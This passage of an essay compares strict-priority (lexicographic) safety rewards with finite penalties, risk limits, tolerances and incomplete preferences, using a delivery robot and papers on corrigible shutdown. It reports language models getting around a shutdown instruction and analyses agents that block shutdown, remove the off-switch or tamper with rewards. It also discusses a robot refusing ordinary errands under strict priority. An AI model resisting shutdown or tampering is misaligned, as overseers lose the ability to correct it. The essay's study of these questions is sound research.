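A smallest positive δ may not exist if the robot has a continuous range of choices. Suppose it can pass a pedestrian at any speed v between 0 and 1 metre per second. It gains v and raises the chance of an injury by v²/1,000,000. With a weight of 100 million on safety, the total is v − 100v², which is highest at v = 0.005. Strict priority for safety would make the robot stop, but increasing a finite weight only slows it further, because the gain per unit of risk grows without limit as v approaches 0.

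Continuous choices cause this problem only when the gain per unit of risk has no upper limit. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on a robot that must get past an unsafe region, and the penalty method produces a path that cuts through it. That result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the region is a circle and the risk is the length of path inside it. Going round the edge is at most π/2 times as long as cutting straight across, so cutting across saves at most about 0.57 metres for each metre inside the circle. A penalty above 0.57 per metre inside therefore keeps the robot out.

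In an unknown environment, the designer can't calculate how large the penalty must be. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about a method that uses a weight to turn a formal specification into a reward. The smallest weight that preserves the best policy depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know them can't be sure of choosing a large enough weight. A lexicographic reward avoids this problem because it doesn't need a weight.

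Strict priority still requires data. If one route has an injury risk of 0.001000 per trip and another 0.001001, the robot needs about two billion trips on each before the standard error of the estimated difference is as small as the difference itself. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* cites the more general result that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for goals in linear temporal logic from a limited amount of experience unless it has extra information, such as the smallest non-zero transition probability.

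*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a nearly optimal policy with an allowed error for each objective. A policy qualifies if it is close enough to the best on the first reward, then, among the policies that remain, close enough to the best on the second, and so on. If the allowed error in safety is one in 10,000, a learner may take a faster route that is riskier by up to that amount. In practice, a lexicographic learner can therefore give up small amounts of safety, as an agent with a large penalty can.

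Very large penalties can also hinder learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid containing lava, with a penalty of between 0 and 5 for touching the lava. Larger penalties made it learn more slowly, while penalties that were too small left it with unsafe policies. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones are equally good in theory. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm estimates a suitable penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. Where actions can misfire, the estimate grows each time the agent enters an unsafe state. This is acceptable in a simulation, but not for a delivery robot that would have to injure people to learn how large the penalty for injuries should be.

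Large penalties can also cause rounding errors. Many programs store numbers in single precision, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. A robot whose safety is worth 100 million in total could deliver three more parcels without its score changing. Measuring safety as a loss from zero helps by keeping the totals smaller, and double precision helps by providing 53 significant binary digits, but neither is enough for weights such as 10²⁸. Storing safety and speed as two separate numbers avoids the problem.

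Finally, B may be unbounded. In a game with no limit on coins, the goal might be "fewest violations first, most coins second". If the designer subtracts M for each violation, the agent will commit one whenever doing so gains it more than M extra coins. Some M is large enough for any single level with a time limit and finitely many coins, but no M is large enough for every level that someone might build. The pair (−violations, coins), compared lexicographically, represents the goal correctly in all of them.

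Scoring n coins as n/(n + 1) caps their value but changes the goal, as it did for parcels. The agent would now prefer one coin for certain to a 50% chance of 100 coins.

### Obeying a shutdown command

The work that a robot could do by ignoring a shutdown command may also have no limit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat shutdown as a test case for strict priority. They want a robot's preferences to meet three conditions:

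- D1: if the human wants it to shut down, it never blocks the shutdown.
- D2: if the human wants it to stay on, it never causes a shutdown.
- D3: its preferences about the task don't depend on whether it shuts down, and its preferences about shutting down don't depend on the task.

D3 implies that the robot's utility is the sum of a value for the task and a value for shutting down or staying on. If staying on always had the higher value, the robot would sometimes block a shutdown, and if shutting down always had the higher value, it would sometimes cause one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that D1 and D2 can both hold only if this value depends on the human's command. The obvious solution is a bonus b for doing what the command requires. In the table, v is the value of the task and c is any positive number:

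| Human's command | Robot's choice | With a finite bonus | With strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on | Stays on | v + b | (c, v) |
| Stay on | Shuts down | v | (0, v) |
| Shut down | Stays on | v | (0, v) |
| Shut down | Shuts down | v + b | (c, v) |

The bonus has to exceed the largest possible difference in task value. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task. For three tasks the bonus has to exceed 30, and for k tasks it has to exceed 10k. Since the number of tasks can be arbitrarily large, no fixed bonus is always enough. Benavoli and colleagues have in mind an experiment by Schlatter and others, in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would lead to their shutdown. Some got around the shutdown instruction and carried on.

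An infinite bonus for obedience fails for much the same reason as an infinite penalty for injuries. Infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so an obedient robot would have no reason to do its task well. A lexicographic pair avoids this problem and works for any number of tasks.

The bonus needs to grow only if the robot receives it just once. A designer could instead subtract 11 from the robot's reward for every task it does after a shutdown command. Each extra task would then lower the total by at least 1, however many there were. This seems natural, because a robot that ignores a standing command disobeys it again with each task. But the penalty fails if a single violation, such as removing the shutdown button, leaves no later commands to disobey. The robot then loses 11 once and can do an unlimited number of tasks without further penalty. Under strict priority, that one violation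 would outweigh all of those tasks. Benavoli and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for tampering.

They also state that the pair represents the same preferences as a sufficiently large finite bonus. This holds for a fixed set of tasks if each choice makes it certain whether the robot will obey. It fails for lotteries, however large the finite bonus or penalty. With a bonus of 11, the robot would accept any chance below 1 in 11 of missing a shutdown command to gain 1.

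Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown a better candidate for strict priority than a rule such as "do not kill", which a robot can never be certain of obeying while it drives. A shutdown command is comparatively clear, and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot.

### A weighted sum of five bounded parts

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach to a similar goal. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, which includes shutting down when asked and neither preventing nor causing a shutdown. Nayebi's agent chooses between acting at once, switching itself off, and proposing an action and waiting for a human's approval. Its utility has five parts:

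| Part | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference: waits for approval | −1 to 1 | a₁ = 34 |
| Keeps the off-switch working | −1 to 0 | a₂ = 23 |
| Tells the truth | −1 or 1 | a₃ = 22 |
| Avoids large or irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | a₄ = 21 |
| Does the task well | −B to B | a₅ = 1 |

Nayebi calls this utility lexicographic, but the agent multiplies each part by its weight and adds the results, so it is a finite weighted sum. The weights must be positive, decrease from a₁ to a₅, and satisfy

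a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + Ba₅
a₃ > a₄/2 + Ba₅
a₄ > 2Ba₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty.

The example weights are large enough when B is 1 and c is 0.1. The conditions become 34 > 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5, 22 > 10.5 + 1 = 11.5, and 21 > 20. The last is the B/δ bound again, since task values span a range of 2 and the smallest difference in impact is 0.1. The condition on a₁ works the same way. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 34 = 68, while the agent could lose at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 on truth, impact and the task. The off-switch needs no separate condition, because waiting never disables it.

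Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in a one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. Such a policy is also best under strict priority, but the full ranking of policies is different. For example, suppose one policy complies fully and scores −1 on the task, while another scores 1 but acts without approval in 1 per cent of cases. The second policy gains 2 on the task and loses at most 0.68 on deference, 0.23 on the switch and 0.21 on impact, so it has the higher utility, although strict priority would rank it lower.

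Nayebi also states that no single scalar reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain class. The proof makes specific assumptions about the reward, which explain the apparent conflict with a utility that is itself one number per round. It assumes that the reward is always zero after shutdown and positive in catastrophic states, and that one available action replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice as large as any genuine reward. An agent that maximises such a reward will resist shutdown and tamper with the reward.

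The weighted sum avoids this result because it rewards deference and penalises unapproved actions, but it is still a scalar. If the tampering action were available, an agent with a high enough discount factor would use it under the weighted sum too. The advantage of five parts is that designers can measure, train and correct each one separately.

### From one round to many

Over several rounds, a violation now may pay off later, so the weights need larger margins. In one round, the example weights give margins of 68 − 67 = 1 for deference, 44 − 23 = 21 for truth and 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 for impact. Call these Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃. Nayebi assumes that, in the worst case, complying now could turn every later round from the best possible into the worst possible. With a discount factor γ, this would cost

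ε₀ = 2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + Ba₅) × γ/(1 − γ).

The multi-round theorem requires all three margins to exceed ε₀. It then limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact at any point in T rounds. That probability is at most

[e + 4m/(1 − γ)] × [1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀)] × [1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹].

Here e is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and m is the largest error in its learned reward for a single round. If both are 0, the agent never fails.

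The requirement on the margins is hard to meet. With the example weights and γ at 0.1, ε₀ is about 22. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist whenever γ is below both 1/2 and c/(2 + c), which is about 0.048 when c is 0.1. That limit is too high, because it assumes the designer can raise each weight without changing the others. The first four weights add up to more than 4a₄, so ε₀ is more than 8a₄γ/(1 − γ), while Δ₃ is less than ca₄. The theorem can therefore apply only if γ is below c/(8 + c), or about 0.012 for the same c. An agent with such a discount factor gives the next round's reward little more than 1% of the weight it gives the current round's, at most.

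The error bound also weakens quickly. When γ is 0.01, weights of 1,560, 1,002, 1,001, 1,000 and 1 satisfy the requirements. Over five rounds, the last factor in the bound is about 101 million, so the combined error in the first factor must be below about one in 22 million for the bound to rule anything out.

For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Capping every round's reward at the same level doesn't help when γ is 1/2 or more, because it reduces the gain from complying now as well as the possible losses later.

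A less pessimistic calculation gives a better result for an agent that plans perfectly. The calculation works backwards from the last round, where the one-round conditions ensure that the agent complies. In the round before, the agent knows that if it complies now it will also comply later, so it can gain only task value from a violation. Over all later rounds, that gain is at most 2Ba₅γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when B and a₅ are 1 and γ is 0.99. Weights of 3,103, 2,003, 2,002, 2,001 and 1 give margins above 198, so they are enough. This assumes that the agent can always comply and that the designer keeps awarding the four safety parts of the reward in full after an approved shutdown. Otherwise, the agent would lose its future rewards for deference and honesty when it was switched off.

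The weight on impact again has to exceed B/δ, which is now 2,000 because the total task value has a range B of 200 and the smallest gap δ is 0.1. If γ is 0.9999, the weight has to exceed 200,000. Some finite weight is enough as long as the total task value is bounded.

Benavoli and colleagues need a lexicographic utility because they put no limit on the number of tasks, while Nayebi can use a weighted sum because the value of each round is bounded and later rounds are discounted. Which proposal to use therefore depends on whether a designer can limit what the agent could gain by disobeying. The limit has to cover everything the agent might do after a violation, including tasks the designer never intended to give it.

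## Constraints, tolerances and incomplete preferences, and the axiom each gives up

Designers who find strict priority too rigid, but don't want to weigh injuries against other goals, can cap the risk of injury, ignore small differences in it, or leave some outcomes unranked. Each of these rules violates an axiom that strict priority satisfies.

### A limit on expected risk

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected return from one reward while keeping the expected returns from others at or above set limits. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot allows at most one injury per 1,000 days. Each plan then has expected earnings and a safety margin, which is 1 minus the expected number of injuries per 1,000 days and must be at least 0.

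| Plan | Injuries per 1,000 days | (Earnings, margin) |
|---|---|---|
| X: drive carefully | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Y: drive recklessly | 2 | (10, −1) |
| Z: stay in the depot | 0 | (0, 1) |

X ranks above Y because Y breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss each morning keeps the robot in the depot (Z) half the time, whichever plan it has. The mixture of X and Z has value (0.5, 0.5), and the mixture of Y and Z has value (5, 0). Both meet the limit and the second earns ten times as much, so the order reverses. This violates independence. It also violates consistency, which is the weaker half of independence and is enough to guarantee an optimal policy in tasks of fixed length.

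The same three plans violate continuity. X is better than Z because both meet the limit and X earns more, and Z is better than Y. But any mixture of X and Y with some chance of Y has a negative margin and ranks below Z, so no mixture of X and Y is exactly as good as Z.

Bowling and colleagues identified both violations using four trajectories, each made of two moves, left or right. In their continuity example, they mistakenly treat "right, right" as breaking the limit, but their table gives that trajectory a constrained return of 1, which is above the limit of 0. The example works with "left, right" instead, because its return of −1 is below the limit.

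A strict priority makes a plan's value jump at zero added risk, and a limit on risk moves that jump to the limit. Extra risk doesn't lower a plan's value until the plan reaches the limit, but exceeding it by one injury in a million days makes the plan worse than staying in the depot. When riskier plans earn more, the best plan takes all the risk the limit allows, so underestimating the risk even slightly puts the robot over the limit.

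### Dice and starting points

With these three plans, the robot does best by tossing a coin between Y and Z, which earns 5 on average. This meets the risk limit on average, but on half of its days the robot runs twice the permitted risk. Without randomness, it can earn only 1.

Eitan Altman's standard book on constrained MDPs establishes that optimal policies may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, illustrates both points with two states, left and right, in a case where only the first step counts. On the right, the agent earns 1 and adds 1 to its margin. On the left, it can stay, which changes nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but takes 1 off the margin. The average margin must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability β, it can move right from there with probability at most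 (1 − β)/β:

| Chance of starting on the left | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability of moving right from there | 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

An agent on the left should therefore act according to how likely it was to have started elsewhere, because the margin from lucky starts offsets violations in unlucky ones.

Strict priority avoids both problems in finite, discounted tasks. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which constrained MDPs violate and lexicographic MDPs satisfy.

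Even with limits, the agent doesn't need memory, because every policy has the same visit counts as some policy that depends only on the current state. With n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. Linear programming can find an optimal policy.

Ruling out randomized policies makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári notes that designers may well want to do so, because it is difficult to explain or take responsibility for a car that acts at random. Eugene Feinberg proved that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Suppose an agent travels between N towns and gets a reward of 1 whenever it leaves home. If it gets home every m steps, its return is 1/(1 − γᵐ), so an upper and a lower limit on the return can force m to equal N. A deterministic policy never repeats a town before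 it gets home, so it meets both limits only if its route passes through every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

### Why a weight can't replace the limit

Replacing the limit with a reward equal to earnings plus λ times the margin does not single out the even mixture of Y and Z that solves the constrained problem, whatever the value of λ. Under this reward, X is worth 1, Y is worth 10 − λ and Z is worth λ. If λ is below 5, the robot always drives recklessly. If λ is above 5, it never leaves the depot. At exactly 5, Y, Z and every mixture of them tie, so the even mixture is optimal, but so is driving recklessly every day.

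This causes trouble in training too. A common method raises the weight while the agent is breaking the limit and lowers it while there is room to spare. In Szepesvári's simulation with one state and two actions, the policy keeps swinging between the two extremes if the weight changes slowly compared with the policy, but settles if the weight changes faster. Nearly all the learning papers Szepesvári knew of in 2020 that updated the two at different speeds updated the weight more slowly.

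Skalse and Abate rank all policies, using the constrained reward for those that miss the limit and the main reward for those that meet it. They prove that no single Markov reward reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the limit.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for constrained problems, while Bowling and colleagues conclude that such problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. The coin toss seems to me a fair test of who is right, and the answer depends on what the constraint is for. Someone who caps a robot's yearly energy use may accept heavy use on alternate days, but a cap on the risk to pedestrians was probably not meant to allow reckless driving every other day.

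A safety filter is another way to impose a limit. It sits between the agent and the environment and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. The filter changes which lotteries are available but not how they are ranked, so the agent can maximise an ordinary reward and no axiom fails. Enforcing the limit then depends on the quality of the filter.

### Three methods on the same routes

Shakerinava and colleagues compare limits, penalties and strict priority as ways of choosing among policies that each have a risk and a cost. Strict priority always gives the lowest attainable risk. The other two may or may not, depending on a number the designer picks. Suppose the robot has three routes:

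| Route | Injuries per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | 1 | 30 |
| Back streets | 2 | 20 |
| High street | 5 | 12 |

The methods then choose as follows:

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Strict priority for safety | Canal |
| Penalty of 12 million minutes per injury | Canal |
| Penalty of 5 million minutes per injury | Back streets |
| Limit of 3 injuries per million trips | Back streets on two trips in three, high street on the third |
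| Limit of 1 | Canal |
| Limit of 0.5 | No route qualifies |

A limit set at the lowest attainable risk leads to the same choice as strict priority. But the designer has to know that risk in advance, and it changes with the environment. If the canal path closes, a limit of 1 leaves the robot no permitted option, while under strict priority it takes the back streets.

### Tolerances and cycles

Instead of capping risk, the designer can tell the robot to ignore small differences in it. Suppose that when two plans differ in risk by more than 0.01, the safer one wins, and otherwise the one with the higher reward wins. Consider three plans, written as (risk, reward):

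- P = (0, 1)
- Q = (0.008, 2)
- R = (0.016, 3)

Q beats P because their risks are within 0.01 of each other and Q has the higher reward. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because its risk is 0.016 lower, which exceeds the 0.01 tolerance. The preferences form a cycle, so transitivity fails and no plan is best.

The robot's choice then depends on the order of the comparisons. If it compares P with Q first and then the winner with R, it ends up with R. If it starts with P and R, it ends up with Q, and if it starts with Q and R, it ends up with P.

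The cycle is more dangerous in training. Suppose a learning algorithm replaces the current policy whenever a new one earns more reward and adds at most 0.01 to the risk. A hundred replacements that each add 0.008 would all pass this test and raise the risk from 0 to 0.8.

The rule also violates independence. It ranks P above R, but if the robot stays in the depot half the time under either plan, at no risk and no reward, the difference in risk shrinks to 0.008 and the rule ranks R's mixture above P's. Continuity fails too, because the ranking of a plan and a safe alternative can reverse at a risk difference of 0.01 without passing through a tie.

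Psychologists disagree about whether people have preferences like these. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported consistent and predictable intransitive choices under specified experimental conditions. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is still lacking. A robot programmed with the rule will have the cycle whether or not people do.

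### Slack from the best option

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) find strict priority too rigid because it forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving. They introduce slack, which lets the agent keep every option close enough to the best available on the first objective and choose among them by the second.

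With P, Q and R available and a slack of 0.01, the lowest risk is 0, so the robot keeps P and Q and picks Q. It always reaches a decision, and the order of comparison doesn't matter. But if P becomes unavailable, the lowest risk is 0.008, so the robot keeps Q and R and picks R. The robot now accepts twice the risk because it lost an option it wasn't going to pick. With a fixed limit of 0.01, it would still have picked Q.

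No ranking of the three plans fits these choices, because the robot picks Q over R in one case and R over Q in the other. The cycle also remains when the robot chooses between two plans at a time, because slack then works the same way as the pairwise tolerance.

Designers can apply slack to whole policies or to single actions. For whole policies, the agent first finds the lowest attainable risk, adds the slack, and treats the sum as an upper limit on risk. The resulting problem is a constrained MDP, so the best policy may again have to randomise.

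Wray and colleagues apply slack to actions. In each state, the agent discards every action whose value on the first objective is more than η below that of the best action. These losses can add up over time to η/(1 − γ), so Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ to keep the total within δ. With γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 0.01, the allowance per step is only 0.0001. Allowing 0.01 at every step could bring the total loss to 1. The small allowance keeps the total within the limit, but it is cautious. A robot that finds just one useful shortcut, which would lower safety by 0.005, has to reject it even though the shortcut would use only half of the total slack.

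The method was tested on route planning for a partly self-driving car, using road maps of ten cities. For an attentive driver, the planner puts travel time first but allows 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where the car can drive itself. For a tired driver, it puts avoiding fatigue first. Near Boston Common, it chose direct routes for the attentive driver and longer self-driving ones for the tired driver. On an ordinary processor, planning took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as with a weighted sum.

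The example also lets the order of priorities depend on the state, which breaks memorylessness. An attentive driver may plan a route that includes a road they would rather avoid once tired. Wray and colleagues show that their solution is an equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a separate player, and that no fixed weights can always reproduce it, even without slack. A finite penalty can imitate one strict priority only if the same objective comes first in every state.

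### Leaving some pairs unranked

The last approach gives up completeness. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's in which some pairs of lotteries have no ranking. One of its theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964) corrected it, showing that the theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger Archimedean assumption.

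Slightly improving one of two options can show whether they are unranked or equally good, because the improvement makes one better than the other if they were equally good but may leave them unranked if they were not.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, give the form that replaces a single utility. If the set of outcomes is compact, as any finite set is, then preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms correspond to a set of utilities, and

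A ≿ B exactly when every utility u in the set gives u(A) ≥ u(B).

Finitely many utilities again form a vector, but its components have no order of priority. Independence, transitivity and mixture continuity still hold. The break-even version of continuity can fail, because a mixture that matches the middle option in one component may not match it in another.

Suppose the designer is sure that an injury is worth more than 1,000 minutes of delay and less than 1,000,000, and won't commit to anything more precise. Two utilities are enough:

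u₁ = −minutes − 1,000 × injuries
u₂ = −minutes − 1,000,000 × injuries.

Any exchange rate in between is a weighted average of these, so it agrees whenever they agree. Now consider a shortcut that saves ten minutes:

| Added chance of injury | u₁ | u₂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Better | Better | Take the shortcut |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | Better | Worse | Unranked |
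| Above 1 in 100 | Worse | Worse | Take the usual route |

In the middle row, either choice is consistent with the preferences, so safety doesn't come first. If the two utilities were safety and speed, a robot could always take the fastest route, however dangerous, as long as no other route was as fast and safer. The designer needs a further rule for unranked pairs, such as keeping a default option unless another is better under every utility. If the default is the usual route, the robot takes the shortcut only when the added risk is below 1 in 100,000. If the default is the shortcut, the robot takes it unless the added risk exceeds 1 in 100.

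Choosing freely among unranked options can also leave the robot worse off. Suppose it swaps a safe 30-minute route for a 20-minute shortcut with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, then swaps the shortcut for a safe 31-minute route. Both swaps are permissible because the shortcut is unranked against either safe route, yet the robot ends up with a route that is a minute longer than its original and no safer. It can avoid this by using some memory to record the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

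In a finite MDP with discounted returns, every policy that no other policy beats is also optimal for some fixed positive weights on the utilities. So an observer watching the robot follow such a policy can't tell whether its preferences are incomplete or it has a definite exchange rate between the utilities. The observer can tell from what the robot does when its preferences don't rank the options, for example whether it asks someone.

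Benavoli and colleagues argue for incomplete preferences partly by studying a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person approve it or switch the robot off. If the person is fully rational, the robot always has reason to defer. But developers usually collect preferences for training language models by showing people two answers and making them choose one. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose at random, and choose differently the next time. The robot would interpret this as irrationality, and if it is confident it knows what the person wants, it has less reason to defer to someone who seems irrational. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that they can't compare the two. This seems sensible well beyond their model, since forcing a choice from someone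 who can't compare the answers records a preference they don't have.

### Rules and axioms

| Rule | Axiom lost | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Large finite penalty | None | The agent accepts a small enough risk for a gain |
| Safety filter with an ordinary reward | None | Safety depends on the filter |
| Strict priority | Continuity | No gain makes up for any added risk |
| Limit on an expected return | Independence and continuity | The best policy may randomise and depend on the starting state |
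| Tolerance between pairs | Transitivity, independence and continuity | There may be no best option, and risk can creep up |
| Slack from the best available option | The same three, when options come in pairs | Removing a rejected option can change the choice |
| Priorities that depend on the state | Memorylessness | Earlier and later plans can conflict |
| Incomplete preferences | Completeness, and the break-even version of continuity | The agent needs a further rule for unranked options |

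## Whether safety needs strict priority

Strict priority gives up only the continuity axiom, so the case for it depends on whether a designer has good reason to hold that no chance of injury, however small, can be offset by a faster delivery. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about moral requirements under the name "lexical priority".

### Harms that are not for sale

The standard example is a choice between killing an innocent person and giving some number of people a mild, short headache. Many people would choose the headaches, however many there were. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called the principle behind this choice "obviously true", and that others count it as part of common-sense morality.

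A finite penalty can't reproduce that judgement, and the difference matters when many copies of a robot run the same software. Suppose the penalty for an injury equals the penalty for a million minutes of delay. If a fleet makes two million deliveries a day and can save a minute on each by driving a little faster, driving faster earns more reward even if it injures one more person every day.

Smith thinks defenders of lexical priority can hold that headaches matter morally only once we have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, without having to call a death infinitely worse than a headache. On this view, there is no exchange rate between minutes and safety, because minutes don't count until the robot has taken its safety precautions.

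Another argument for strict priority is practical: a designer has to fix a finite penalty before knowing everything the agent could gain by ignoring it. An agent that learns may find gains nobody foresaw, and a software error can make it see gains that don't exist. If a faulty update makes every parcel appear 1,000 times as valuable, a robot with a finite penalty will accept 1,000 times as much risk per parcel. Under strict priority, the error doesn't change how much risk the robot accepts. Peter Vamplew and others argued in 2022 that a single scalar reward is not enough. In Shakerinava and colleagues' summary, the argument is that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour in safety-critical settings.

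Strict priority protects only against errors in estimating gains. Even a tiny error in estimating risk can determine the robot's choice, regardless of what else is at stake.

The same reasoning appears outside computing, where some researchers want to replace expected utility with a precautionary principle for severe environmental harms, such as catastrophic climate change. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* offers a way to state that principle within decision theory.

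### What follows from irreversible failure

Some failures end everything that could have come after them. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, tries to derive strict priority from this fact alone, without assuming that anyone prefers survival to profit. The games in question contain a failure state, such as bankruptcy, that nobody can leave. The rules of the game specify no payoffs after failure, so any number a modeller puts there is an arbitrary addition. Kirk therefore requires three things of a ranking of strategies:

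- The ranking doesn't depend on the payoffs a modeller assigns after failure.
- Two strategies are equally good if each has some chance of never failing and both lead to the same distribution of histories when they don't fail.
- Among strategies with the same chance of surviving to each date, and some chance of never failing, the ranking follows expected payoff given survival.

The three requirements don't imply Kirk's conclusion that survival must come first and payoff second. Ranking strategies only by expected payoff given survival meets all three, yet it places a strategy that survives 1 per cent of the time and then earns 11 above one that survives 99 per cent of the time and then earns 10. The requirement about equal histories even rules out putting survival first, because it forces a tie between two strategies that earn the same when they survive, even if one survives far more often.

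Kirk may have meant that requirement to apply only to strategies with equal chances of survival. In that case, the score

1,000 × chance of never failing + expected payoff given survival

meets all three requirements, and it has an ordinary finite exchange rate between survival and payoff.

Kirk's later results exclude this score by adding the condition that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number must leave the ranking unchanged. But a designer who converts earnings from euros to cents would also convert the price of failure. Requiring the ranking to stay the same when only the earnings are rescaled amounts to assuming that failure has no price. The condition also doesn't require survival to come first, since a ranking that puts payoff first and uses survival to break ties satisfies it too. Kirk accepts that several coherent alternatives remain, including bounded utilities and threshold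 rules.

The proposed ordering also gives odd results, because it compares the chances of surviving to each date in turn and the earliest difference decides. A plan with a 0.1 per cent chance of failure at the first step and none afterwards therefore ranks below a plan that is certain to fail at the second step. Kirk presents the ordering as the limit of ever larger penalties for failure, but the penalties in that result apply to the total risk across all dates, so they would favour the plan with the 0.1 per cent risk. Ranking strategies by their chance of never failing avoids the problem, and Kirk's framework allows it.

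Ordinary rewards already partly account for irreversibility. A robot that earns up to 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 loses at most 100 if it destroys itself, because its rewards stop. This loss is finite, and irreversibility supports strict priority only if the value of continuing to operate has no upper limit. The designer also still has to decide how bad killing a pedestrian is, because the robot can keep delivering parcels afterward and so loses no future rewards.

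### Fetching a coffee

The most familiar objection to giving safety strict priority is that a strict rule against killing would forbid ordinary activities. Benavoli and colleagues imagine telling a robot to take the car and fetch a coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority may refuse.

Smith's version is a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Suppose the drive has a 0.00000001 chance of killing someone, or 1 in 100 million. (Smith's paper gives this as 1 in 10 million by mistake.) If a death has utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), the two options are worth:

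- drive: (−0.00000001, 0)
- stay at home: (0, −1)

Staying at home wins, and it would still win if the drive could cure a million headaches.

Most people would drive, and this is the classic defence of continuity. If their preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they must think a death is at most 100 million times as bad as a headache. Refusals alone can't prove that someone gives safety strict priority, but one informed decision to accept a small added risk of death for convenience shows that they don't, unless they ignored the risk when deciding.

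The judgement about headaches is harder to defend given the same numbers. If 100 million people each make the drive, we should expect about one death, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Anyone who thinks all these drives are permissible seems to accept a policy that sacrifices about one life to relieve 100 million headaches, even if they would reject that trade when offered it directly.

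The robot can't always avoid risk by staying in the depot, because a customer who doesn't get their medicine may be in danger too. Under strict priority, it must then do whatever reduces injuries most. If the first number counts every injury in the city, and salting an icy pavement would reduce the chance of someone slipping by one in ten million, the robot would have to salt the pavement before delivering any ordinary parcel. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, draws a similar conclusion about charity. If producing great art takes strict priority over improving lives that are barely worth living, all charitable money should go to art, because training one more person always has some chance of leading to a masterpiece.

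Strict priority can also leave the second objective with no effect, because that objective counts only when risks tie, and real estimates of risk almost never do. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory on a grid where ties do occur, because every dangerous square carries the same 0.1 chance of harm. A robot on real streets might estimate the risks of two routes at 3.1 and 3.2 in a billion, and it would take the first route even if the trip took three hours longer.

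The designer could round risks to the nearest one in a million. This creates ties and, unlike a tolerance between pairs, can't produce cycles. But risks of 0.51 and 1.49 in a million count as equal, while 1.49 and 1.51 count as different. Small risks can also add up unnoticed over many separate decisions, as they can under a tolerance.

### Two permitted acts that are forbidden together

Philosophers raised the problem that risk poses for moral rules before anyone raised it for lexicographic rewards. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. Someone who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong has to decide how likely the skier must be to be innocent for shooting to be forbidden.

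Huemer extends the problem to every theory with a strict priority, and finds three possible answers:

- Any chance of breaking the rule is too much. This forbids almost everything. If one must never break a promise, for instance, any action at all might break a promise one has forgotten.
- Only certainty is too much. The rule then almost never applies, since almost nothing is certain.
- There is a limit, such as 5 per cent. Below it, a large enough benefit can justify the risk, and above it nothing can.

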